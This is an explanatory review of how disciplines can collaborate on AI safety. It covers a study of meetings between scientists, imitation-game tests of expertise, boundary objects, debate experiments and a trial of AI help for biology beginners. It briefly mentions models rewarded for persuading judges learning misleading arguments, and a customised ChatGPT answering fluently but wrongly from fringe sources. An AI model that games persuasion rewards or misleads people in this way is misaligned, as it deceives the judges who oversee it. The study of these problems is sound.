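| Partial | 1.9% | +1.2 (range −0.2 to +2.6) |
| Complete | 12.6% | −1.0 (range −1.7 to −0.2) |

The gain for partial overlap is the study's best-known result, but it is based on about 300 pairs and its range includes zero. Even if the gain is real, it may come from having someone in the conversation who already worked in two clinical areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, rather than from an ideal distance between fields. Most participants had one area, and two such people overlap either completely or not at all, so a partial overlap requires at least one person who worked in two areas.

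The loss among people in the same area is harder to reconcile with the first study, in which they were the most likely to apply together. Lane and colleagues suggest that a close deadline favours familiar partners, while over several years people gain more from someone whose knowledge differs from their own. They also found that people in the same area cited each other less after talking, and suspect that competition was the reason. Both explanations are plausible, but the data cover only what the scientists published and don't show their reasons.

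Some conversations had an effect without leading to a joint paper, so an organiser who counts only joint papers would miss it. Lane and colleagues looked at the subject keywords that librarians attach to medical articles, and counted those that one scientist had used before the meeting and the other took up afterwards. Among pairs whose earlier work overlapped moderately, such keywords made up 7.7% of later keywords if the two had talked and 4.1% if they had not. The difference is about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single article has.

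In Paris, the gains seemed to come from laboratories with little in common. Moving into the same building raised the chance of joint work by 1.8 percentage points among pairs whose earlier papers shared few keywords, compared with 0.6 points among more similar pairs. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because their margins of error overlap. The larger increase was significant only at the 10% level, and the smaller one could have been due to chance. When dissimilar laboratories did publish together, their most-cited paper of the year drew about 40 more citations after the move than before it.

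The length of contact could explain why the Harvard and Paris results differ. Two people who share a problem may notice it in an evening, while people from distant fields may need to meet regularly for years before they find one. No study has tested this by varying the length of contact, but a planner could reasonably act on it because doing so requires little more than patience.

### Planning conferences, retreats and workshops

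At Harvard, people were more likely to apply together if they had spent 90 minutes in the same room of 28 to 43 people, each of whom had to explain an idea. Coming on the same evening had no significant effect, and neither did having neighbouring posters, so this evidence gives only weak support to an AI safety conference that just brings several disciplines to one venue. On their posters, participants answered three questions in at most 300 characters each: what the research question was, why it mattered and what the research needed to succeed. The last answer is especially useful across disciplines, because a virologist who doesn't follow an engineer's method can still tell whether "someone who can judge laboratory protocols" describes her.

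Organisers would probably do better to form groups around a problem than around a discipline. A session on whether chatbots help beginners do dangerous biology would give virologists, statisticians and engineers something in common from the start. Random mixing would pair many people who have no problem in common, and at Harvard such pairs showed no detectable benefit.

Funding may also matter. Everyone at the Harvard meetings could apply for a grant within weeks, and nobody knows how much the conversations would have achieved without the grants. A workshop that ends with a call for small joint grants would be closer to the arrangement that worked.

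Participants spent about 600 hours in the Harvard rooms, or about 75 hours for each extra pair. That is time well spent if the projects are good. A retreat that flies people in for several days costs far more per person, so it has to produce more or better collaborations to be worth it. For people from distant fields, the retreats that some fellowships hold make more sense as the start of regular contact than as the only contact. In the survey by Schunn and colleagues, long-distance partners who met more often in person tended to rate their project as more successful (a correlation of 0.60). This is thin evidence, since there were only 15 such projects, and partners may also meet more often because a project is going well.

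Meetings could have a larger or smaller effect in AI safety than they did at Harvard. Harvard's researchers worked for one medical school and could look each other up in an online database, so they had less to learn from a meeting than a psychologist and an engineer on different continents would. But they could also follow up on a good conversation more easily, by walking to the next building.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that used several of these ideas. The workshop, held over two days in September 2025, was about how people and AI systems can work as teams. Its 70 participants came from 43 institutions in eight countries, and about half worked in machine learning and half in the social sciences. A survey beforehand helped the organisers choose topics. The first half gave everyone some shared background through tutorials,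 talks and posters. For the second half, the organisers formed six groups, each with a balance of disciplines, which rotated through the topics. Each topic had two leads, one from machine learning and one from the social or decision sciences.

Pairing leads from psychology and engineering is sensible because a psychologist can notice when engineers are about to reinvent a known theory of trust, and an engineer can say which of the psychologist's proposals nobody could build. The participants produced a common list of obstacles. They most often named the lack of a theory of how people and AI interact, and also complained that companies keep much of the relevant data private. Chen and colleagues turned the discussions into a research agenda that draws on both fields.

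The workshop shows that organisers can recruit evenly from two disciplines and produce a joint agenda. It is unknown whether the paired leads contributed to this, because no topic had only one lead for comparison. Chen and colleagues do not report how many participants went on to work together, and their own paper offers little evidence on this, since six of its seven authors were at Carnegie Mellon University. The participants had applied to an interdisciplinary workshop, so they were probably more willing to collaborate than most of their colleagues.

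Future organisers could learn more with little extra work by randomly assigning the people from each discipline to groups, keeping the group lists and checking later who had published or applied for grants together. A single workshop would be too small to show an effect. Dividing 70 people into six groups puts about 370 pairs in the same group. At the Harvard rates, one of those pairs would apply for a grant together, compared with 0.6 if the groups had no effect. Organisers would have to pool results from many workshops or count something more common than grant applications, such as pairs who arranged a call in the following month.

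## Learning to talk with specialists in another field

Once a virologist and an engineer have agreed to work together, they have to understand each other well enough to plan a project. The survey by Leahey and colleagues suggested that difficult communication is one of the things that slow interdisciplinary projects. Neither partner can learn the other's job in a few months, so in practice the collaboration depends on how much of a field a person can learn by talking to its specialists.

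### Fluency without practice

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, a 2002 paper by the sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguishes two kinds of specialist knowledge. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as growing a virus or training a model. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work, and people gain it by talking with specialists for a long time. Besides knowing the jargon, someone with this fluency can follow a technical argument and make sensible judgements about it.

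The term came out of Harry Collins's fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the 4-kilometre version would gain the remaining sensitivity from its length. Collins, who knew the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement the larger instrument would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he considered it the kind that hard work would remove. Collins found this weak point in the director's case without being able to do the calculations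 or build any part of the detector.

Scientists rely on the same ability among themselves. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) points out that each gravitational-wave physicist practises one or two specialties and learns about the others mainly through conversation. Managers choose between technologies they have never built, and peer reviewers assess methods they have never used. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) gives an example. Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, believed that a Japanese detector was noisy because light scattered off the inside of its tube. Collins had learned on a visit there that shaking the tube left the output unchanged. When Collins told him this, Sanders accepted that the scattered light was not to blame, although he had not shaken the tube himself.

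Collins and Evans also propose the strong interactional hypothesis, a much bolder claim that a person who has learned a field only through talk could, in principle, be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. A group of people who had never played tennis could not develop the language of tennis. But once players have developed it, an individual who has never held a racket can learn to understand the game by talking with them for long enough. Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a conjecture meant to provoke research. They admit that it is hard to prove or disprove, because someone who passes the test may have learned from more than talk, and someone who fails may not have had every chance to learn.

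### The imitation game

Collins and Evans tested for interactional expertise by adapting the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a particular group sends written questions, typically six to eight, to two hidden people. One belongs to the group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. The judge then decides which is which. Pretenders pass if judges can't pick them out more often than they would by guessing. One fooled judge proves little, so most of the experiments compare success rates across groups.

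Collins and Evans began with colour-blind people, who spend their lives among others who talk about colour. If talk is enough, they should be able to pass as people with normal colour vision. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong*, Collins reports that judges with normal vision could not tell them from people who see colour normally. People with normal vision were less successful at pretending to be colour-blind, which fits the theory because few of them have spent much time listening to colour-blind people.

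Ribeiro and Lima think the difference reflects the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can ask a question that exposes a pretender, while judges with normal vision have no similar question to ask. Collins and Evans accept that the judge's knowledge affects the result, but reply that a colour-blind pretender still has to give plausible answers. Another weakness is that most colour-blind people can see some colours, so they don't depend entirely on talk.

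Blind people provide a harder test. In a small experiment, they passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person could see whether a tennis ball had touched the line. A blind participant answered that tennis players are seldom level with the line and that nobody could see a gap of one millimetre. The blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood, so they may have kept some visual knowledge, although the judges could ask only about adult life. Judy Kim and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports their finding that the blind group had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone.

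Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) got a less clear-cut result in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a busy street and to describe their thoughts aloud. Everyone did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Another 221 people then read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and judged whether each was genuine. Some of these judges were mobility specialists, sighted professionals with an average of 13 years' experience teaching blind people to get around.

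Arsal and colleagues measured how well judges told genuine descriptions from imitations with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(share of genuine descriptions judged genuine) − z(share of imitations judged genuine)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who is only guessing gets a score of 0. The percentages below give the approximate accuracy at each score for a judge who leans towards neither answer.

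| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretend to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretend to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Blind judges were the best at catching sighted pretenders, as the theory predicts. But sighted judges also caught blind pretenders more often than chance would allow, which Arsal and colleagues had not expected. At least in this version of the game, a lifetime among sighted people was not quite enough for blind people to pass as sighted. The two experiments differ too much to say why. Judges in the later one couldn't ask questions, and describing how you would cross a street may be harder to fake than answering a question about tennis. Length may also have helped judges spot sighted pretenders, whose descriptions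 averaged 184 words, compared with 338 for blind participants' genuine descriptions.

Of these groups, the mobility specialists are the most like a professional who works with another discipline. They scored higher than other sighted people at spotting sighted pretenders, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Thirteen years of working with blind people may have taught them something that this test was too small to confirm, but there was no clear sign that it made them as good as blind judges. The specialists didn't play the pretender, so the study doesn't show how well they could have spoken as a blind person.

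### A sociologist among physicists

Collins also took the test himself, and *Nature* reported the result in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, none of them mathematical, which Collins and a second physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then received both sets of answers, knowing that one came from Collins. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that seven said they couldn't tell who was who, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

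Nobody identified him correctly, so he passed. The two wrong choices don't show that he was more convincing than the physicist, because two people guessing would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The comparison also used only one physicist, whose answers may have been unusually good or bad. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and excluded personal questions, such as who had supervised the person's doctorate. That was fair, because they wanted to test technical understanding.

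By 2015 Collins was attending about one physics meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he arranged a more elaborate test. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff University, set eight questions. One asked why a future detector would go underground, and another asked how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work.

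The expert markers were four gravitational-wave physicists who had not answered the questions. Collins also had social scientists mark the answers, and he marked them himself. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each one 4 points for "knows GW physics", 3 for "understands", 2 for "unconvincing" or 1 for "does not know GW physics". Total scores could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 informed social scientists | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
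|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The expert markers scored Collins two points below their fellow specialists and six above the other physicists. Per question, the specialists averaged about 3.4 points, Collins 3.1, the other physicists 2.4 and the social scientists 2.1. With only one to three people in each group and no figures for how much individuals varied, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The six-point gap is more believable, but it still depends on three people.

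If this result holds up, the fact that the other physicists did poorly matters more for collaboration than Collins's success. They had physics degrees and worked in the same department as the specialists, yet their answers scored just above "unconvincing". The best of them had learned about the subject from seminars, committee papers and articles at the level of a popular science magazine. A biologist who shares a building with machine learning engineers and goes to some of their talks may also learn less than people assume.

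The uninformed social scientists gave all four groups between 17 and 20 points, so they could barely distinguish an expert from an amateur. An engineer who interviews virologists for a safety project has much the same problem, because a fluent but wrong answer will sound like a correct one. Having another virologist sit in on the interview would be a simple precaution.

Collins's own marking showed how fluency fades. He marked down the physicists' answers about the underground detector because he thought the main reason for going underground was to escape gravitational disturbances from changes in air density. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. He believed that a short conversation could fix technical gaps like this, but that losing touch with people was harder to fix. Of 45 people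 who emailed about a possible detection in September 2015, he knew roughly 20. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40, and so would have had a better idea of how seriously to take each message.

### Does talk alone produce useful partners?

Collins also visited the detectors, so he didn't learn from talk alone. Ribeiro and Lima argue that understanding depends on practising a skill, or at least on being close to people who practise it. Collins and Evans answer that a visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of unfamiliar displays, and learns almost nothing about gravitational waves from them. The visits mostly helped Collins by bringing him close to the people he needed to talk to. They also think the experiment with blind people shows that watching a practice isn't necessary for understanding it.

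However, they concede that seeing a practice helps people learn its language efficiently, and that a fieldworker would be foolish to refuse a chance to take part. This matters more to a safety project than the philosophical dispute, because a team wants its members to learn quickly and has no reason to keep the virologist from trying the computing work. An afternoon spent training a small model together would probably save several hours of explanation.

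*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, raises another objection, about the imitation game's ban on mathematical questions. When the reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about the ban, the physicist said that mathematics was central to the job. The reviewer would also rather have a physicist from a different field referee a technical paper than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because general skill with mathematics, instruments and data matters more than a qualitative grasp of the issues.

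The 2015 test gives each side some support. Physicists from neighbouring fields wrote less convincing answers than Collins did, so their general training was no substitute for knowing the specialty. But Collins later asked two physicists at another university to mark the answers, and one gave the specialists 25 points and Collins only 19, a larger difference than any other marker gave. Collins suspected that writing style had played a part. A physicist with broad training may also have noticed something missing from his answers that the specialists overlooked. One marker is too little evidence to decide, and since nobody had to do a calculation, the test can't show who would have caught a mistake in one. That is a serious limitation for machine learning, where an error in handling data can ruin an experiment.

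Even a perfect score would not prove that someone is good to work with. Collins answered alone and in writing, whereas collaborators have to admit when they are lost and notice when a partner has misunderstood them. Collins and Evans treat this social skill as separate from interactional expertise, and say that an expert who lacks it may never show what they know. Fluency can also tempt people to overreach. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself, disagreed with the physicists and ended up in a heated argument. He later called the attempt futile. He thought that the decision about LIGO's noise belonged to Barish, who had to take responsibility for it. The imitation games did not compare the work of teams that differed in how fluent their members were in each other's fields, so the benefit to a team remains an inference.

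The hardest problem for a short programme is time. Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. The blind players had lived among sighted people all their lives. Collins and Evans rank degrees of immersion from a lifetime, through about ten years for a fieldworker like Collins, to one or two years for more typical fieldworkers. A fellowship of a few months is shorter than any of these.

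A lower standard might be enough. Two other critics, Plaisance and Kennedy, would extend the term to anyone who can "interact interestingly and productively" with practitioners. Collins and Evans object that such a loose definition would let people with strong opinions and little knowledge claim a say in technical questions. Their example is parents who came to believe, from painful experience, that a vaccine had caused their child's autism. The objection is a good reason for caution in public disputes, but it has less force within a team that includes a virologist, because nobody there needs to rely on the engineer's verdict about viruses. A short programme can reasonably aim for productive conversation instead of full fluency, but the imitation games don't show how long even that takes.

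### Who should learn whose language

Before the first detection of gravitational waves, some astrophysicists joined the physicists who were building the detectors. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) uses them as an example of one form of *trading zone*, a setting in which groups exchange work despite different languages and aims. The astrophysicists learned the language of gravitational-wave physics and acted as emissaries from their old field instead of continuing to practise it. This arrangement saves effort because a few people do most of the learning while the rest carry on with their work.

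A domain expert who joins an AI company will probably become an emissary, even if nobody plans it. A lone biologist hears engineers talk about models all day, while each engineer hears only one biologist. Like a blind person in a sighted society, she is surrounded by the other group's language, and she is likely to end up understanding the engineers better than they understand her. This does little harm if the project mainly needs someone to write exam questions or check a model's answers for errors.

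Engineers need to know some biology when a project's difficult decisions are about biology. Suppose a team is running a laboratory trial with beginners, like the one by Hong and colleagues, and the biologist objects that the chosen task would fail half the time even if skilled people did it. Engineers who don't know how often laboratory work normally fails can't weigh this objection against the cost of changing the design. They must either defer to her or overrule her without understanding the problem. At least one engineer on such a project should spend time with biologists, preferably several, because an engineer who talks to only one can't tell which of her opinions are standard in the field.

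An emissary also needs to keep up with her original field. Collins fell behind on gravity gradients even though he still went to a meeting every year, so a virologist who spends several years at an AI company may well fall behind on virology. This is a guess from one person's experience in another science, but time for conferences and regular calls with former colleagues costs little compared with a salary.

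How much each partner should learn depends on which decisions they have to make together. Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim interactional expertise ask themselves which questions they would fail in an imitation game, and whether those failures would damage their work. As a short exercise, each partner could write down a few decisions the project will require, such as when to discard a participant's result or whether two versions of a model are similar enough to pool. The other partner explains how they would decide, and the one who wrote the list marks the answers on the four-point scale from the 2015 test. A low mark matters only if both partners must agree on that decision.

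### Language models as interpreters and technical partners

Newcomers to a field also have to learn what not to read. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection whose early claims other physicists had rejected, published a paper that seemed to support those claims. When the sociologist Harry Collins asked around, he found no one else who had read it. To an outsider, the paper seemed to report a major discovery, and two decades later it still passed a leading preprint server's automatic screening. A physicist could quickly have told a newcomer to ignore it. Without that advice, the newcomer might have built a project on it.

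Language models could now take over some of this explaining, since they can define terms, summarise papers and answer any number of basic questions at any hour. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, doubt that models know what specialists ignore, because models learn from text and not from years in a community. To test the models' understanding, they asked several to write up an invented discovery for a physics journal, a merger between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of ten. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected a system with such a heavy black hole.

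This was a small demonstration with a trick question, and models have improved since, so it is poor evidence of what current systems would miss. But it still shows that domain experts who use a model to learn about machine learning may unknowingly build a false assumption into a request, and a model that simply carries out the request will leave the mistake in place. A human partner can miss it too, though one who has to run the experiment has a strong reason to object.

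Collins and colleagues then gave a customised version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers about the fine structure constant, a basic number in physics, with instructions to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists marked its answers to five questions and gave most of them 0 out of 10. The ordinary version, which ran on the same GPT-5.1 model, scored between 6 and 10, which suggests that an unmodified model could already give a newcomer a fairly sound account of mainstream opinion. The customised version was just as fluent, so a reader from another field would have had little reason to distrust it. Few teams would write such instructions on purpose, but anyone who builds an assistant from a folder of papers should have a specialist choose them.

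These experiments tested what models say about physics, not whether a model can help a biologist and an engineer understand each other better, or whether a biologist with an AI agent can run machine learning experiments without an engineer. An agent that writes and runs the code would remove the most obvious need for a technical partner. The biologist would still have to judge whether the result answers the safety question, for example whether a model failed a test because it lacked the knowledge or because the instructions confused it. She could ask the agent, but to recognise a bad answer she would need some fluency in machine learning or a colleague who has it.

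## Shared tests, protocols and terms that disciplines can work on together

Learning another field well takes years, but people can cooperate much sooner if they share something concrete to work on. A biologist and an engineer can use the same exam question or laboratory protocol even if they explain its purpose quite differently. Sociologists and historians have studied how sharing such things keeps people working together, mostly in projects that succeeded.

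### A museum with five sets of aims

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell to direct it. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) draws on the museum's letters, field notes and manuals to explain how people with very different goals built it.

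Grinnell wanted to show how changing environments drive natural selection, and he needed a huge number of specimens with exact records of place and time. Alexander had little interest in the theory and wanted to document California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped scientists would make their conservation work more credible. Trappers wanted money or information about hunting. The university's administrators judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought them.

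These aims sometimes clashed. Trappers saw only the commercial value of a skin, so they killed animals with a blow to the head, and Alexander complained about the broken skulls. Grinnell responded by standardising methods. Collectors noted the habitat and time of capture in a fixed notebook format, and they preserved and labelled every animal in the same way. An amateur could follow these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, and a zoologist could use the records decades later. The rules also had to be simple enough to follow while camping in the wilderness. Because they covered only how to collect, people could follow them without agreeing on why they were collecting.

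Star and Griesemer call something a *boundary object* if several groups share it but understand it differently. It has to be flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. The shared version is loose, and each group adds detail for its own use. For example, amateurs and biologists used maps of California with the same outline, but the amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps divided the state into ecological "life zones".

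Star and Griesemer found four kinds of boundary object at the museum. The last column suggests what each might look like in AI safety.

| Kind | At the museum | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed collection that each group can draw on | The specimens | A database of conversations with a model |
| Ideal type: a simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | A profile of the typical novice who might misuse a model |
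| Coincident boundaries: the same outline with different contents | The map of California | One hospital ward, where engineers count a model's errors and doctors count delays |
| Standardised form: a fixed way to record information | The collectors' notebook | An incident report |

Star and Griesemer acknowledge that their account favours the managers, because the university's archives kept Grinnell's and Alexander's papers while the amateurs' records are scattered. The trappers might have described the cooperation less warmly. Alexander also paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, so it is impossible to tell from this museum alone how much of its success came from the notebooks and how much from her money.

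After the concept became popular, Star (2010) objected in *This is Not a Boundary Object* to how people were using it. Many writers had focused on different groups interpreting an object differently, which is true of almost anything. Star pointed out that, in the original concept, the object also has to fit the groups' information needs and working arrangements, and people have to move back and forth between the loose shared version and their own detailed ones. The museum's notebooks meet both conditions because collectors filled them in on expeditions and zoologists turned the entries into species lists and maps. A mission statement that nobody uses in their work is not a boundary object, even if everyone reads it differently.

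Star also warned that boundary objects are not useful at every scale. Two virologists with the same training hardly need one, and a word shared by thousands of researchers may be too vague to organise anybody's work. In another passage of the same essay, quoted by Moore, she warned that administrators and regulators tend over time to force the loose and detailed versions into one standard. If a company turned a team's working checklist into a compulsory form, the biologist might no longer be able to add the details her experiment needs. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a university guide to the idea, suggests that deliberate attempts to create boundary objects run into trouble when people focus on the object and neglect the process that produces it.

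### Trading zones

The historian Peter Galison came to a similar idea while trying to explain how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics cooperate when each group has its own standards of proof. In *Trading with the Enemy*, he describes a trading zone as a place of "incomplete coordination", where two people can, for example, exchange a salt shaker for a statuette without agreeing on what either is for.

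In one of his examples, from around 1990, mathematicians were counting the curves of a certain type on a surface, and string theorists had found another way to get the answer. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. The number was useful because both groups understood it well enough to see that one of them was wrong, even though neither could follow the other's methods.

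Trade between disciplines can also change the more prestigious one. During the Second World War, theoretical physicists built radar with radio engineers, who simplified a component by ignoring any detail that didn't affect the relation between its input and output. The physicist Julian Schwinger later applied that method to quantum theory, in work that led to a Nobel Prize. An AI company that hires a psychologist only to supply facts about people may therefore miss a way of setting up problems, which could be the more valuable contribution.

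If trade continues, the partners may develop a common language. Galison compares this to the growth of a pidgin, a simplified language between traders, which sometimes becomes a full language that people grow up speaking. Biochemistry developed a full language of its own, while "neutronics", which nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to turn into a field after 1945, more or less died out. Jeff Shrager describes a smaller case in an abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page. On an online platform called BioBike, biologists and programmers built up a vocabulary for analysing genomes, whose terms were both words in their conversation and commands in a programming language. A command has to be precise enough for a computer to carry out, which probably exposes some misunderstandings that would go unnoticed in conversation.

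Collins, Evans and Gorman argued in 2007 that a new common language is only one possible outcome of collaboration. They classified collaborations by whether the partners cooperate freely and whether they end up with one culture or remain distinct, and *Trading Zones Revisited* later elaborated this classification.

| | One shared culture | Separate cultures |
|---|---|---|
| **Free cooperation** | Inter-language: the partners create a new language, as in biochemistry | Fractionated: a boundary object, or a few people fluent in both fields, connects the partners |
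| **Coercion** | Subversive: one group's language gradually displaces the other's | Enforced: the weaker group does as it is told and learns little about the other |

Free cooperation between separate cultures is a realistic hope for a short AI safety project. The project may still drift towards coercion if engineers choose the test, own the data and can end the specialist's contract. The 2007 paper allows for such movement from one type to another. The arrangement is probably healthier if the specialist can change the shared test and not just fill it in.

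### Debate with people in every role

In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wanted to know whether debate between two AI systems would work with real people as judges. The models of the time argued too poorly to test this. Their solution, summarised in OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), was to have people play the debaters as well as the judge. These experiments would involve no machine learning, but their results were meant to guide the design of AI systems.

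The rules of the debate can serve as a boundary object. A machine learning researcher sees them as a draft training procedure. Models rewarded for persuading the judge will learn whatever arguments do so, so the researcher needs rules under which honest arguments beat misleading ones. A psychologist sees the same rules as an experimental task and can vary the wording of the question, the length of the debate or what the judges believe beforehand.

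Irving and Askell gave two examples of what engineers might overlook. Including the word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an action to be, and people choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complicated. An engineer who trained a model on such answers could mistake an effect of wording for a fact about human values. Irving and Askell thought that most AI safety researchers lacked the background to run these experiments, and they sought help from economists, political scientists and lawyers as well as psychologists. OpenAI planned to hire social scientists full time, and several of its researchers helped organise a workshop with a social science centre at Stanford.

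The proposal assumed that lessons from human debaters would carry over to machines, although machines might argue more skilfully or deceive more easily. Later experiments have tested parts of the proposal. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people short written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard reading questions, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues came closer to the original plan with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. People who had read a story debated a question about it before judges who had not read it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

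Debate between models also helped human judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, described earlier, but the judges' accuracy stayed much lower. The results therefore seem to depend heavily on the topic and the judges, though the studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

Models now argue fluently, so the original reason for using human debaters mostly no longer applies. The case for using human judges is stronger, because Carro and colleagues found that models are a poor substitute for them. These experiments support Irving and Askell's view that researchers have to test debate on people. Nobody compared tests designed by mixed teams with tests designed by engineers alone, so the experiments don't show whether mixed teams design better ones.

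### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The trial by Hong and colleagues needed a wider range of specialists. It tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that resembles the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the separate tasks did not add up to a complete project. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 participants worked with the internet alone and 77 with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Staff told them what to achieve but not how.

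Ten of the twelve authors worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Five of the twelve designed the study, eight collected data, four analysed it, and only Alyssa Mathiowetz did all three. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and decided whether publication was safe. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and staff from several AI companies helped with design and operations. Two of the funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the advisory board. They had no authority over the design, but their seats gave them some say in whether the results were published.

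These specialists shared a written definition of success for each task. In cell culture, participants had to grow cells through three rounds and keep a set share of them alive. A biologist can take success as a sign of a healthy culture, a statistician can record the result as a yes or a no, and someone who assesses AI risk can take success to mean that a beginner has overcome one obstacle. They could all use the definition without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

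The team also revised its definitions. On the second day it let people with less accurate pipetting move on to later tasks, because few had met the original standard. After the trial it lowered the threshold for producing the harmless virus, because participants had received too little of one ingredient to reach the original threshold. The investigators and analysts did not yet know who had used AI, so they couldn't choose a threshold that favoured either group, which would normally be a concern when a threshold changes after data collection. The biologists could therefore correct an unrealistic standard without spoiling the statisticians' comparison, a good example of the movement between shared and specialised versions that Star described.

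The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (range 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

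The range is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. A standard formula for the number of participants needed in each group shows why this matters:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement. Hong and colleagues expected rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study predicted 12% and 27%, which would have required about 115 people per group. Each group would have needed about 350 people to detect a doubling from the observed rate of 6.6%.

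Pilot tests and expert advice had made the tasks look easier than they were. A statistician can't tell whether 18.8% is a sensible guess about laboratory work, and a biologist may not realise how strongly the trial's size depends on it. Teams could guard against an overly optimistic guess by also asking the biologist for a pessimistic one and calculating the sample size for both.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main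 result. The trial is fair evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

### Mistaking a benchmark for the harm

Before the trial, the main evidence about AI and dangerous biology came from benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test. An engineer can use its score to compare models, and a virologist can use the same score to judge how much a model knows. But the score is misleading when read as the probability that a beginner will succeed. Hong and colleagues note that people often interpret these benchmarks this way, although experts wrote the questions in technical language. A beginner may also not notice when an answer is wrong.

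The trial showed some of this gap. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but chose the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

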